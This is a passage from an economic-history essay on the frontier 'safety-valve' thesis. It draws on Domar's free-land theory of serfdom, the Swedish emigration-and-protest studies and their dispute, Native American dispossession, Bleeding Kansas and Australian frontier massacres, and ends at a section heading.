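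In a more realistic version, farmers also need tools, livestock and skill, and some land is better than the rest. An owner of unusually good land can then hire free workers at the going rate and still make a profit. Domar thought such estates would stay rare as long as a good worker could save or borrow enough to start his own farm.

### How Russian peasants lost the right to move

Domar took the Russian history mainly from the historian Vasily Kliuchevsky. Moscow fought powerful neighbours from the second half of the fifteenth century onward. It spent 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595 at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden, and it fought the Crimean Tatars almost continuously. Ivan the Terrible reportedly had more than 300,000 men under arms during one of these wars. Taxes could not pay for such armies, so the government gave its soldiers estates and expected them to live on the labour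 of the peasants there.

The peasants were still free, and there were too few of them. Great landowners drew them away from the soldiers' estates with protection and privileges. In 1552 Moscow began its conquest of the Volga, which opened a large area of better soil. Peasants left the centre in great numbers to escape heavy taxes, Ivan's persecutions and Tatar raids. The new land worked as a safety valve for them, but their departure was a disaster for the soldiers who depended on their labour.

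Those soldiers pressed the government to stop peasants from leaving. When leaders of the gentry militia negotiated with the king of Poland in 1610 and 1611 over whether his son should take the throne in Moscow, they demanded a clause that prohibited peasants from moving. The government had its own reason to agree, because migration disrupted tax collection. Even the villages objected to departures, since each village was collectively responsible for its taxes and the remaining families had to make up the difference. The great landowners had favoured free movement because they usually won the competition for labour, but their power had declined. Russian peasants, who had been free before 1550, were serfs by 1650.

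Historians disagree about how peasants were tied to their landlords. Kliuchevsky emphasised debts that peasants could never repay, while Boris Grekov and Jerome Blum put more weight on laws. Domar found the debt explanation puzzling, because landlords would not have needed laws to keep peasants who were already tied to them by debt.

The shortage of labour influenced Russian taxes and ideas of social standing. In the seventeenth century the government replaced its basic land tax with a household tax, and Peter the Great later introduced a head tax. Novelists in the first half of the nineteenth century still described a landowner's standing by how many "souls" (registered male peasants) he owned and seldom mentioned the size of his land.

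In terms of the wage formula, the Volga gave Russian peasants a high r. The state responded by preventing them from using it.

### Where Domar's explanation falls short

Free land does not always produce serfdom, as the American North shows. Governments have also sometimes imposed serfdom where no free land was left, and Domar cites the Russian Ukraine in the eighteenth century as an example. Serfdom also depends on politics, which his model takes as given. He admitted that this weakened the model, and that he could not explain governments' choices without help from historians and political scientists.

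England after the Black Death of 1348 is the most awkward case for him. The plague killed a large part of the population and left land plentiful, yet serfdom did not return. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* describes the rival explanation of Michael Postan, Douglass North and Robert Thomas, who argued that the shortage of people weakened serfdom because peasants could move to vacant holdings.

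Domar's own answer was political. The plague probably struck estates unevenly, so landowners who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract new ones, and those who had lost few wanted to keep theirs. The two groups could not unite behind a ban on movement, and Richard II's government made only half-hearted attempts to impose one. Domar rejected the idea that a switch to sheep, which need more land and fewer workers, had made serfs unnecessary. He pointed out that legal exports of English wool fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400.

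In Domar's account, serfdom ends when the extra output of a free worker exceeds the extra cost of employing one. Suppose a free worker produces 120 and earns a wage of 90, while a serf produces 100 and costs 40 to keep. Freeing a serf would add 20 to output but 50 to costs, so the owner keeps his serfs. If the population then grows until land is scarce and the free wage falls to 50, freedom adds only 10 to costs, and the owner does better by letting the serfs go. He can live on rent, because his former serfs have nowhere else to farm. In Domar's phrase, they become free "provided they stay poor", since they gain the right to leave when they have little to gain by leaving.

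### Wakefield's plan to make land expensive

Domar later discovered that others had made his argument first. The Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer had tested it against extensive anthropological and historical evidence in 1900 and traced part of it to Edward Gibbon Wakefield, an English promoter of colonies.

Wakefield approached the problem from the employer's side. From 1829, he argued that colonies with almost free land were chronically short of hired labour. An employer might pay for workers to come from England, then lose them to farms of their own soon after they landed. Wakefield proposed that governments sell colonial land at a "sufficient price", high enough that a new arrival would have to work for wages for several years before he could buy any. The government would spend the proceeds on bringing out more labourers. The founders of South Australia adopted a version of the plan in the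 1830s.

Wakefield gave up one of Domar's three elements, free land, to keep the other two, free workers and employers who could live off their property. If a higher land price reduces a labourer's outside option from 60 to 30 during his years of saving, the wage under the formula is 51 instead of 72, without any law to stop him from leaving. The arrangement was milder than serfdom because the labourer could eventually buy a farm, but it deliberately weakened his bargaining position. A government that raises the price of land can therefore stop an open frontier from helping workers long before all the land is settled.

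### When scarce labour leads to coercion

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model that can produce both Domar's result and its opposite. An employer decides how much to spend on "guns", which include weapons, guards, friendly courts and the confiscation of workers' identity papers. At the same time, he offers a contract that sets pay and punishment according to whether the work succeeds. If the worker refuses, she escapes with her outside option minus the harm the guns can do to her.

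An employer who wants hard work has to reward success, and the harder his employee works, the more often he has to pay. Coercion lets him pay less, because she will accept worse terms when refusing is more dangerous, so coercion is most valuable to employers who demand the most effort. In the model, a worker with a better outside option works less hard, and her employer coerces her less. Coercion always reduces their combined welfare, since the employer spends resources merely to transfer income from the worker to himself.

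A shortage of labour has two opposing effects on coercion in this model. With fewer workers, less output reaches the market and its price rises, so each worker's effort is worth more and employers coerce more. This is close to Domar's argument. But a shortage also raises what workers can earn elsewhere, for example in towns, so employers coerce less. Coercion increases only if the shortage raises the price of output by more than it raises what workers can earn elsewhere.

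Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this difference may explain why serfdom declined in Western Europe and spread in the East, although both had lost population. They argue that in the East the loss probably did more to raise the price of farm goods than to improve peasants' alternatives.

The other benefit of a frontier is that it makes the economy more productive. In the wage formula, a rise in y increases a free worker's pay. But in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer, because the employer has more to gain from forcing her to work. New land that enriches employers can therefore help free workers and harm coerced ones.

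The employer in their model makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the wage formula is not part of it, but the formula can still illustrate the effect of "guns" if we subtract the harm they threaten from the worker's outside option. Suppose a worker has an outside option of 60 and her master can inflict harm worth 40 if she tries to leave. Her effective outside option is 20, and with y at 100 and b at 0.3 she gets 44. A free worker with an outside option of only 30 gets 51. Good land nearby can therefore leave a worker who cannot safely reach it with a lower wage than a free worker whose alternative is poor.

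A frontier therefore improves the weaker party's terms only if that party is free to leave, in practice as well as in law. Open land does not guarantee that freedom. Russian landowners wanted to abolish it because the Volga was attracting their peasants. In the United States, western land strengthened the bargaining position of free workers in the North but gave enslaved workers in the South no bargaining power, and their owners took many of them west by force.

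## Did the chance to leave weaken protest at home?

Defenders of the safety-valve thesis also believed that cheap land weakened protest at home. Higher wages in the East would not prove this, because better-paid workers can more easily afford to strike.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms for this question in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). *Exit* means leaving a firm, an organisation or a country that has become unsatisfactory. *Voice* means trying to change it from within, for example by complaining, striking or voting. Hirschman suggested that exit could weaken voice, because when a government's critics emigrate, fewer remain to press for reform. Under the safety-valve thesis, a frontier has the same effect.

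The chance to leave could also strengthen protest, because people who can leave have more bargaining power and risk less by protesting. In the eighteenth century the French statesman Turgot argued that the refuge America offered would "oblige the European governments to be just and enlightened". Hirschman himself later argued that exit could support voice, after considering the wave of democratisation that followed Europe's mass emigration.

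Both effects can appear in a single decision. Suppose a union would be worth 10 to a worker, but joining carries a one-in-four chance of losing his job, which he would count as a loss of 60. His expected loss is 15, so he stays out. If his sister in Minnesota then offers to send him a ticket, losing his job becomes a loss of only 20. His expected loss falls to 5, and he joins. But if life in Minnesota looked better than the job he already had, he would leave, and the union would lose him. The overall effect on protest depends on how many people leave and how many of those who stay become bolder.

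### Frost, ports and Swedish emigration

About 1.3 million Swedes emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mainly to the United States. That was equal to a quarter of Sweden's average population over the period. The country's labour movement, the trade unions and the Social Democratic Party, grew up in the same decades. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, a 2018 working paper published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019, Karadja and Prawitz asked whether places that lost more people ended up with more protest or less.

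Comparing those places with others could mislead. If harsh landowners drove people abroad and also suppressed unions, emigration would appear to weaken protest even if it had no effect. Karadja and Prawitz therefore looked for a cause of emigration unrelated to local politics. They found one in the unusual frosts during the growing seasons of the 1860s, which ruined harvests and set off the first great wave of departures. Nearly one percent of the population left in 1869 alone. More than 95 percent of emigrants sailed from Gothenburg or Malmö, so families living near either port could leave more cheaply.

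Karadja and Prawitz counted a month as a frost shock if its number of freezing nights was more than one standard deviation above the local average for that month. They added up the growing-season shocks from 1864 to 1867 for each of roughly 2,400 municipalities, and the median municipality had three.

They relied on the combination of frost and living near a port, and controlled for each separately, because each might affect local politics on its own. A ruined harvest might make people poorer or strain the local budget, and a port might affect politics through trade. Suppose there are two villages near Gothenburg and two far away, with severe frost in only one village of each pair. The political difference between the two distant villages shows roughly what frost does where emigrating is expensive. If the difference is larger near the port, the extra part should come from emigration, provided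 that frost didn't affect villages near a port differently for some other reason.

The early departures had lasting effects because emigrants helped their relatives follow. Up to half of Swedish emigrants travelled on tickets sent from America. A one-standard-deviation increase in the combined measure raised a municipality's emigration between 1867 and 1920 by 14 percent. Frosts outside the growing season, which do little harm to crops, had no clear effect on emigration.

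### More emigration, more protest

Protest was stronger where more people had left. Karadja and Prawitz estimate the following effects.

| Outcome | Increase in emigration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of the labour movement, 1900–1920 | 100% | +2.3 percentage points |
| Participation in the 1909 general strike | 10% | +0.32 percentage points |
| Vote for left-wing parties, 1911–1921 | 10% | +1.2 percentage points |
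| Turnout in the same elections | 10% | +0.8 percentage points |
| Local welfare spending per head, 1919 | 100% | +1.1 kronor |

The effect on membership would move an average municipality to about the 90th percentile. It is not detectable before 1900, but the movement was tiny until then, with only 2,308 members nationwide in 1890. The increase in welfare spending equals 40 percent of the 1919 average.

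Welfare spending was also higher in these places in 1918, before equal voting rights reached local elections. Richer people's votes could then count up to 40 times as much as others', so ordinary citizens could not have forced the higher spending by voting. Local elites may have made concessions to keep people from leaving or protesting, although Karadja and Prawitz could not rule out other explanations. They cite similar evidence from the American South, where Robert Margo found that local governments discriminated less in school spending because black families might move away.

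The town of Ljusne shows how emigration could help organisers. Its main employer owned every building and banned union and political activity among his workers. In 1906, after the local Social Democrats sent an angry telegram to the king, the employer dismissed the leaders, and the police threatened others with eviction. More than a hundred workers emigrated rather than give in. Their departure took protesters out of Ljusne, as the safety-valve thesis would predict, but the possibility of leaving had also made it less dangerous to defy a man who controlled their homes. National newspapers reported the exodus, and the employer's reputation suffered badly.

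Unions elsewhere encouraged emigration too. In Stockholm they ran English classes and helped colleagues leave. After the general strike of 1909 ended in defeat, a socialist newspaper urged workers to emigrate.

Karadja and Prawitz checked several other explanations. The effect on union membership remained even when they assumed that no emigrant would have joined a union. It therefore could not be fully explained by the departure of non-joiners, which would raise the membership rate without changing anyone's behaviour. The effect also remained when they measured membership per industrial worker, so the growth of industry could not fully account for it. They did not find more members of free churches or temperance lodges in high-emigration areas, which one might expect if emigrants' letters were spreading American ideas in general.

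Emigration had not made these municipalities' populations any smaller by 1890 either, mainly because fewer of their people had moved elsewhere in Sweden. Lasting relief from crowding therefore cannot explain what happened to their politics.

All this contradicts the simplest version of the safety-valve thesis, in which a country has a fixed amount of discontent and every departure removes some of it. The Swedes who stayed seem to have become more willing to organise because they could leave.

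Strikes and left-wing votes are not the same as violent revolt, however. Some Swedish politicians wanted to restrict emigration, but in 1913 a public commission recommended political reforms to persuade people to stay. A coalition of Liberals and Social Democrats adopted universal suffrage in 1919. Emigration may have made revolution less likely by encouraging both organised protest and concessions.

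### The dispute over the Swedish result

The economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom (2020) disputes these findings. He argued that about 30 percent of Swedish emigrants were missing from the data in a way that biased the results, and that Karadja and Prawitz had not properly controlled for other differences between the areas around each weather station. He found that correcting either problem made the relationship between emigration and politics disappear.

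Karadja and Prawitz replied in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom* (2020). They ran two tests, which indicated that the missing emigrants had not biased the results. They also objected that his control for weather stations removed most of the differences in frost that the method relies on, which would make any effect hard to detect.

The frost measurements came from only 32 stations, so neighbouring municipalities often shared a reading, and the 2,400 municipalities provide far fewer than 2,400 independent cases. Both sides have a point, because leaving out differences between stations discards much of the evidence, while keeping them means some other regional difference could have produced the result.

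In *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, Pettersson-Lidbom (2022) added that frost and distance predict emigration too weakly to support the method, and that Karadja and Prawitz should have controlled for migration within Sweden. The second objection depends on what caused that migration. Frost near Gothenburg may have sent some people into the city, then Sweden's second largest, and their departure could have changed politics in the places they left, independently of emigration. But if people stopped moving within Sweden because they could go to America, as Karadja and Prawitz believe, controlling for internal migration would hide part of the effect they wanted to measure.

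The Swedish evidence is therefore suggestive, and the size of the effects is uncertain. Even if Pettersson-Lidbom is right that there was no relationship, his result does not support the simple safety-valve thesis, which predicts that emigration reduced protest. Better support comes from modern Italy, where Karadja and Prawitz note that Anelli and Peri (2017) found that emigration during the Great Recession held back political change.

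### Two revolutions beside an open frontier

Russia is a harder case for the safety-valve thesis, because it had two revolutions while Siberia still had land for settlers. Peasants had moved there in growing numbers since the end of serfdom, and the Trans-Siberian Railway, begun in 1891, made the journey much easier. More than a million had gone by 1905. The government then promoted resettlement as a remedy for land hunger. About three million more people, most of them peasants, crossed the Urals between 1906 and 1914, though several hundred thousand came back.

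The flow was large but could not by itself relieve the pressure on land. Three million people moved in nine years, or about a third of a million a year, while the population of European Russia was growing by well over a million a year. Most villages would have become more crowded even if no settler had returned.

The timing also complicates the comparison. The revolution of 1905 broke out before the largest wave of resettlement, during a war with Japan when the army needed the railway to Siberia. Rural unrest did decline after 1907, when resettlement was near its peak, but the government was also suppressing rebels by force. By 1917 the First World War had almost stopped the movement of settlers. The February uprising that year began with workers and soldiers in Petrograd protesting over bread and the war, and most of them would have had little use for a farm in Siberia.

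Open land was not enough to prevent a revolution, and the Russian case makes Hegel's remark about the French Revolution and Germany's forests look too strong. Resettlement may still have calmed some districts, since two revolutions cannot show how much unrest there would have been without it. But when the state lost control of the countryside in 1917, peasants seized the estates next to their villages, so land thousands of miles away had evidently not made them give up their claim to land nearby.

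### Did the frontier keep American socialism weak?

The United States never developed a socialist party comparable to Sweden's, and the frontier is one of the oldest explanations. In *Why Is There No Socialism in the United States?* (1906), the German economist Werner Sombart listed the availability of western land among the reasons, along with workers' high standard of living and the American political system. In the historical survey *Internal Migration*, Ferrie writes that since Marx's time people have credited migration with preventing the radicalisation of American labour. But he means migration in general, and the changes of occupation that often went with it.

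Only a small part of that migration was to the frontier. Of the men Ferrie traced from 1850 to 1860, 47 percent changed counties, about six times as many as went to the frontier. Studies of eleven mid-century cities found that 56 percent of residents were no longer in the same county ten years later, though this includes people who had died. Turnover was highest among lower-class workers.

Constant migration of this kind could weaken a labour movement even if it made nobody happier. A union branch that loses half its members every ten years has to keep finding new organisers, and newcomers may not trust one another enough to strike. Ferrie notes that out-migration left political power in many places to the few residents who stayed. Most of these moves were between settled counties, so they would probably have continued without a frontier.

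This may also help reconcile the American and Swedish cases. In the Swedish districts with the most emigration, people moved less within Sweden, so they may have known their fellow workers for longer. One organiser who had lost his job in Ljusne said that the only two places in the world for him were Ljusne or America. The chance to leave may strengthen protest when most people stay put and can threaten to leave together, and weaken it when people move constantly. No study described here tests this idea directly.

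Socialist voting also fits the frontier explanation poorly. In the 1912 presidential election, the Socialist Eugene Debs won about six percent of the national vote but about 16 percent in Oklahoma, where the government first opened land to settlers only in 1889. His party did better in several thinly populated western states than in the industrial East. Australia, another settler society with a vast interior, had a national Labor government as early as 1904, although its frontier was poorer than the American one and might have done less to relieve discontent.

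Other explanations do not involve land. Most white American men could vote long before unions became strong, whereas the Swedish labour movement grew partly by campaigning for the vote. American workers were divided by race, language and religion, and the electoral system made it hard for a third party to win seats. The frontier may have added to these obstacles, but the evidence that it was the main one is weak.

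### What the frontier left behind

The frontier may have affected American politics more through the places people settled than through the places they left. *Frontier Culture* (Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse 2017, published in *Econometrica* in 2020) measured how long each county was on the frontier between 1790 and 1890. A county counted as frontier while it was near the moving line of settlement and had fewer than six people per square mile. The paper used unusual names for children as a sign of individualism, on the reasoning that parents who choose them care less about fitting in.

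In the nineteenth century, people in frontier counties were more likely to have unusual names, a sign of individualism. Long after the frontier closed, people in counties that had spent more time on it were still more individualistic and more opposed to redistribution, the use of taxes and public spending to reduce inequality. The pattern holds within both the North and the South, and in both urban and rural areas. Bazzi and his colleagues attribute it partly to *selective migration*, the greater tendency of individualistic people to move to the frontier, and partly to the experience of living there. Effort was more likely to bring success on the frontier than in the East, so settlers had reason to think that people deserved what they earned.

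These findings support Turner's broad claim about character. They could help explain why Americans have shown less interest in socialism, but the mechanism is different from a safety valve. The attitudes Bazzi and his colleagues found are strongest in the former frontier, not in the East, and have outlasted the open land by more than a century. Their results do not show that frontier people protested less about every issue. A farmer who opposed welfare spending might still join a campaign against railroad charges.

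Settlers in other countries did not necessarily develop the same politics as those in the United States. García-Jimeno and Robinson (2011) point out in *The Myth of the Frontier* that almost every Latin American country also had a frontier in the nineteenth century. If open land alone made a country democratic and prosperous, much of Latin America should have followed the same path as the United States.

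*The Turner Hypothesis in Comparative Perspective* (2009) proposed that the frontier's effect depended on how governments allocated frontier land, and therefore on the political institutions already in place. It compared 21 countries in the Americas by the share of their land that was still frontier in 1850 and the strength of the limits on their rulers' power that year. Among countries with the worst institutions, those with more frontier land are poorer today, while among countries with better institutions, those with more frontier land are richer. The frontier's effect on democracy was positive in both groups, but larger where institutions had been better.

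The comparison covers only 21 countries, so other differences between them could explain the result. But it fits Henry George's complaint about landlords in California. Where rulers answered to few people, they could give frontier land to their allies, which made powerful families richer. A landless worker could then live beside an enormous frontier and still have no farm to move to, so he could not credibly threaten to leave.

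## Conflict that frontiers moved or created

Settlers could take up western land only after governments had dispossessed the people living on it, and the settlers then fought one another over it. Critics object that defenders of the safety-valve thesis count the conflicts a frontier may have prevented in Boston but leave out those it caused in Georgia and Kansas.

The omission is large. The railroad strike of 1877, among the deadliest labour disputes in American history, killed about 100 people. The removal of the Cherokee Nation in 1838 and 1839 killed perhaps 4,000. Nobody knows how many violent strikes the frontier prevented, but it would have had to prevent about forty on the scale of 1877 to offset the deaths the removal caused.

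### How the land became "free"

In 1763 the British government forbade its colonists to settle west of the Appalachians. According to the textbook chapter *Frontier and Grid*, this Proclamation Line was partly a reward to the Cherokee and the Haudenosaunee (the Iroquois confederacy), who had sided with Britain against France. Colonists resented it, and George Washington secretly had his agents buy land beyond it. In the 1783 treaty that recognised American independence, Britain gave up its claim to everything east of the Mississippi. Native nations held most of that land and took no part in the treaty.

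The United States then acquired land mostly by treaty, but often after a war or under the threat of one. *Greg Grandin’s Frontier Thesis and the Ecological Imagination* (U.S. Intellectual History Blog, 2020) summarises a recurring sequence that the historian Greg Grandin describes: settlers invaded Native land, fighting broke out, federal troops arrived to defend the settlers, and a new treaty usually moved the boundary west. Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations in 1871 and then took land mostly by statute.

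The most important of these statutes was the Dawes Act of 1887, which broke up land that tribes had held in common. The government gave each family a plot, usually 160 acres, and could sell the rest to settlers as "surplus". On a reservation of 200,000 acres with 500 families, this policy of *allotment* would use 80,000 acres and leave 120,000 for sale. Many families later lost their plots too, through sales, debt or unpaid taxes. Native nations held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy.

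Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, measured the loss over the whole period. They used treaties, court records and tribes' own archives to match each tribe's earliest documented lands with its present ones. Tribes once had a documented presence across about 2.7 million square miles of what is now the contiguous United States, and today they have recognised land in about 165,000, a fall of 93.9 percent. Several tribes often used the same land, so Farrell and colleagues also counted each place once for every tribe there, which puts the loss at 98.9 percent. Of the tribes in the historical records, 42.1 percent now have no recognised land.

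These percentages are approximate. Farrell and colleagues counted a whole county as tribal land if a tribe had any territory in it, which overstates some historical areas, while gaps in the records understate others. The present-day total also includes large parts of Oklahoma where tribes do not own most of the land. But the loss would still be large after any plausible correction.

### One removal, from Georgia to Oklahoma

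Early presidents had encouraged Native nations to adopt American ways, and the Cherokee did so more thoroughly than most. They had a two-house legislature, courts and a written constitution, and some of them owned slaves. None of this protected them once Georgia's planters wanted their land for cotton and prospectors found gold on it. Georgia declared that its own laws applied on Cherokee land. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president offer Native nations land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their land in the East. The House approved it by only 102 votes to 97.

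The Cherokee fought Georgia in court. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce the decision. Georgia was already dividing the land into lots of 160 acres, or 40 acres in the gold district, and giving them away to its white citizens by lottery.

In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty at New Echota that gave up all the nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in the West. They had no authority from the Cherokee government. The principal chief, John Ross, sent Washington a protest with about 15,000 signatures, but the Senate ratified the treaty with one vote to spare.

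Most of the nation was still there when the deadline came in May 1838. General Winfield Scott arrived with about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen, who drove families out of their houses and into camps. Disease spread through the camps that summer. Most of the survivors travelled some 800 miles that autumn and winter, and the last groups arrived in March 1839. The usual estimate is about 4,000 deaths among 16,000 people, though estimates vary widely. In June 1839, Cherokee opponents of the treaty killed three of the leaders who had signed it, and the feud lasted for years.

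The government had promised the Cherokee that the new land would be theirs permanently. In 1893, after years of federal pressure, they sold the Cherokee Outlet, a strip of about six million acres. More than 100,000 people raced to claim plots there on 16 September, two months after Turner read his paper in Chicago. This was the second time the Cherokee had supplied "free" land to settlers. Congress then imposed allotment on the rest of the Cherokee Nation's land, which became part of the state of Oklahoma in 1907.

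### Slavery in the territories

Expansion also set settlers against each other. Before the Civil War, most politicians agreed that Congress could not abolish slavery in the states where it already existed. But Congress governed the western territories, so the national argument about slavery became an argument about whether to allow it there. Each new state also added two senators, so the outcome affected the balance of power in Washington.

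The Northwest Ordinance of 1787 had banned slavery north of the Ohio River, but the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 opened a much larger area with no agreed rule on slavery. In the Missouri Compromise of 1820, Congress admitted Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one, and banned slavery in the rest of the Purchase north of latitude 36°30′. For a generation afterwards, Congress tried to keep free and slave states in balance by admitting them in pairs. Open land eased the conflict during those years because there was enough for both sides.

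That arrangement could last only as long as both sides kept getting new states, and most of the remaining Purchase lay north of the line. The annexation of Texas in 1845 and the war with Mexico that followed gave the South new land, but also left Congress fighting over whether to allow slavery in another half-million square miles. The House voted to ban slavery from everything taken from Mexico, and the Senate refused. In 1850 Congress admitted California as a free state and let settlers in the rest of the conquered land decide for themselves. There were 15 free and 15 slave states in 1849, but by 1860 the number of free states had risen to 18 while the number of slave states had not changed.

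In 1854 Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois wanted to organise Kansas and Nebraska, both north of the old line. To win Southern votes, his Kansas–Nebraska Act repealed the ban and let the settlers vote on slavery. Whichever side moved more people there first would win, so both sides had a reason to hurry and to frighten the other away. *Frontier and Grid* describes how opponents of slavery sent more than a thousand settlers, many with rifles, while its supporters intimidated residents. In the March 1855 election, armed Missourians crossed the border to vote. The territory had fewer than 3,000 eligible voters, but the count exceeded 6,000.

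Kansas soon had two legislatures and two constitutions. In May 1856 a proslavery force attacked the town of Lawrence, and a few days later the abolitionist John Brown and his followers killed five proslavery settlers. The political killings probably numbered in the dozens, far fewer than the deaths in the wars against Native nations, but newspapers all over the country reported them. Some of the disputed land already belonged to peoples whom the government had removed from the East. Farrell and colleagues mention the Cayuga, a third of whom had to move from New York to Kansas in 1846.

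The struggle broke up the national parties. Opponents of the Kansas–Nebraska Act formed the Republican Party in 1854. Its main aim was to keep slavery out of the territories, but in 1857 the Supreme Court held in the Dred Scott case that Congress had no power to do so. In 1860 the Democrats split over a Southern demand that the federal government protect slavery in the territories. Abraham Lincoln, the Republican candidate, won the presidency with about 40 percent of the vote, promising to leave slavery alone where it existed and stop it from spreading. South Carolina seceded in December, and six more states had seceded by the beginning of February. Kansas entered the Union as a free state in January 1861, after senators from several seceding states had left the Senate.

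### How far did the frontier cause the Civil War?

The last attempts at compromise suggest that the territories mattered a great deal. Senator John Crittenden of Kentucky proposed restoring the Missouri line and extending it west to California. Lincoln was willing to reassure slaveholders about slavery in the existing states, but he would not accept it in new territory. The seceding states wrote a constitution that protected slavery in any territory they might acquire.

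Belief in the safety valve made the quarrel harder to settle. Many Northerners saw the West as the place where a poor man could become independent, and small farmers feared that they could not compete there with plantations using unpaid labour. Southern leaders also feared losing access to new land. Hiram Warner, a Georgia congressman, told the House in 1856 that slavery was doomed once it was confined within fixed limits. Both groups wanted the same land to relieve their problems at home. Southern politicians also opposed giving it away as small farms, and Congress passed the Homestead Act only after most of them had left.

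Even so, open land by itself did not cause the war. Settlers filled Ohio, Indiana and Illinois without a comparable fight, because Congress had banned slavery there before most of them arrived. Brazil had slavery and an enormous frontier, but slavery was legal throughout the country, and Brazil abolished it in 1888 without a civil war. Some of the American dispute had little to do with the West. When South Carolina declared its reasons for seceding, it dwelt on Northern states' refusal to return people who had escaped from slavery.

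The most defensible conclusion is that slavery caused the Civil War and the frontier helped determine when it came. Expansion postponed a decision about slavery after 1820, then forced one in the 1850s. Without the West, North and South might have fought later over something else, or the slave states might have felt safe enough to stay in the Union.

The struggle for Kansas is the part of this history most relevant to a frontier with no inhabitants. Unlike the Cherokee removal, it could have happened on empty land, because it required only two groups that expected the division of new territory to decide which of them would be stronger. Applying this to the settlement of space is an inference from one case, in which slavery made the stakes unusually high.

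### Counting massacres in Australia

Australia's frontier was very violent, and sheep and cattle runs took up much of its good land. The colonial governments claimed the land without making any recognised treaties with Aboriginal peoples. Historians at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales have made a national map of the massacres that followed, covering 1788 to 1930.

One definition of a frontier massacre is the deliberate killing of six or more relatively undefended people in one operation. The threshold is six because people who lived by hunting and gathering often moved in groups of about twenty. Killing six people would remove almost a third of such a group and leave the survivors less able to find food or resist another attack.

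The attacks are hard to document because the attackers usually kept quiet and reports used euphemisms such as "dispersal". The researchers compared more than 90 newspapers with police files, settlers' diaries and Aboriginal accounts. Some of the most reliable testimony came decades later, when attackers no longer feared arrest. The researchers rated the evidence for each site on the map from one to three stars, and where the records give a range of six to ten deaths, they counted six.

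The final version, completed in November 2024, lists 438 sites and at least 10,657 deaths. The previous version listed 421 sites but more deaths, 11,257. The researchers had since reduced several very high figures that rested on weak, late sources, which makes the new total easier to trust. The total is still far from a full count of frontier killings, because it leaves out attacks with fewer than six victims and massacres for which the researchers found too little evidence.

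Colonists did most of the killing. Only 13 of the recorded massacres had non-Aboriginal victims. The University of Newcastle's *Australia's frontier violence exposed* reported, at an earlier stage of the count, that 97 percent of the dead were Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people. Soldiers, police or other government agents took part in about half of the massacres. Courts convicted and hanged attackers for only one massacre, at Myall Creek in 1838.

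The dates and places of the massacres are the best evidence that settlement drove the violence. Massacres spread across southern Australia until about 1860, peaked in Queensland in the 1860s and 1870s, and continued in the far north until the late 1920s. They followed the edge of settlement rather than the bulk of the colonial population. In each region, massacres became rarer once colonists had taken the land. The closing of the frontier ended this kind of conflict mainly because Aboriginal people had lost.

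### The New Western History

American historians were slow to make conquest central to the history of the West. Nugent (2020), in *Does Turner Still Live?*, dates the change to Patricia Nelson Limerick's *The Legacy of Conquest* (1987), the founding book of the *New Western History*. Limerick wanted to study the West as a place where many peoples lived and competed, rather than as a process that moved westward and stopped in 1890. The idea of a frontier, she wrote, "required that the observer stand in the East and look to the West". Defenders of the safety-valve thesis take this eastern view when they judge western land by its effect on eastern workers.

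Limerick also doubted that the frontier had a clear end. One could date the end to the 1840s, when the United States acquired Oregon and the Southwest, or to 1934, when a new grazing law ended most homesteading. She preferred, half in jest, the moment when Indian war dances became a tourist attraction. Nugent adds that settlers completed more homestead claims between 1900 and 1920 than in the previous forty years.

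None of this refutes the claim about labour. Swinford's *Turner Is Still on the Burner* cites a critic who noticed that Richard White's 1991 history of the West still relies on the idea of a safety valve, though it avoids Turner entirely. William Cronon's *Nature's Metropolis*, from the same year, gives the indirect valve some support by showing that Chicago and the farms and forests around it formed a single economy. Western land could affect city wages indirectly only through connections of that kind. The New Western historians mainly changed which people and harms belong in the account.

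### Grandin's argument that expansion pushed conflict outward

Grandin (2019), in *The End of the Myth*, accepts that the valve worked and argues that this was the problem, because expansion let American leaders offer land, markets or a war abroad instead of settling disputes at home. He quotes the Massachusetts politician Caleb Cushing, who in 1850 called empire a safety valve for a society's "explosive or subversive tendencies" (quotation repeated in Jacobin's *A Monument to Disenchantment*, 2019).

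Grandin's clearest example is the age of Jackson. In an interview with VICE, he said that politicians in the 1820s and 1830s could give propertyless white men the vote without worrying that they would elect a labour party, because the same men could also get land. Indian removal supplied that land, so on this account, dispossessing the Cherokee allowed the franchise to widen peacefully among whites.

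Conflict at the frontier also spread back home. Grandin calls expansion "both a valve and a throttle", since each war released old hatreds and prepared new ones. His model case is the Spanish-American War of 1898. The Nation's *The Myth of the American Frontier* recounts that white Northerners and Southerners celebrated fighting on the same side again. Veterans then helped lead an armed uprising against a multiracial political coalition in Wilmington, North Carolina, and other veterans later revived the Ku Klux Klan.

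This argument is hard to test, because almost any event will fit if calm at home shows that the valve is working and violence at home shows the throttle. The war with Mexico brought in more land than any other war the United States fought, yet the country split apart 13 years later, which is the opposite of what a simple valve would produce. Grandin's account does better if it predicts both that expansion calms quarrels among people who share the gains and that it creates new ones with those who lose and over how to divide the spoils. The 1850s fit that version well. The war with Spain in 1898 fits it less clearly than he suggests, because white Northerners had largely abandoned Black Southerners by 1877.

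Grandin's argument is weaker about the present, because leaders can evidently go on promising expansion long after the open land has gone. He argued that expansion had run out by the time of Donald Trump's border wall, so extremism could only turn inward. But the reviewer for the U.S. Intellectual History Blog pointed out that Trump still talked as if nothing were limited. Trump began his second term by pressing claims on Greenland and Panama. In Chotiner's interview, *The Historical Roots of Donald Trump’s Aggressive Nationalism*, Grandin said that no president since James Polk in the 1840s had spoken that way about new territory.

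### The thesis as a claim about class

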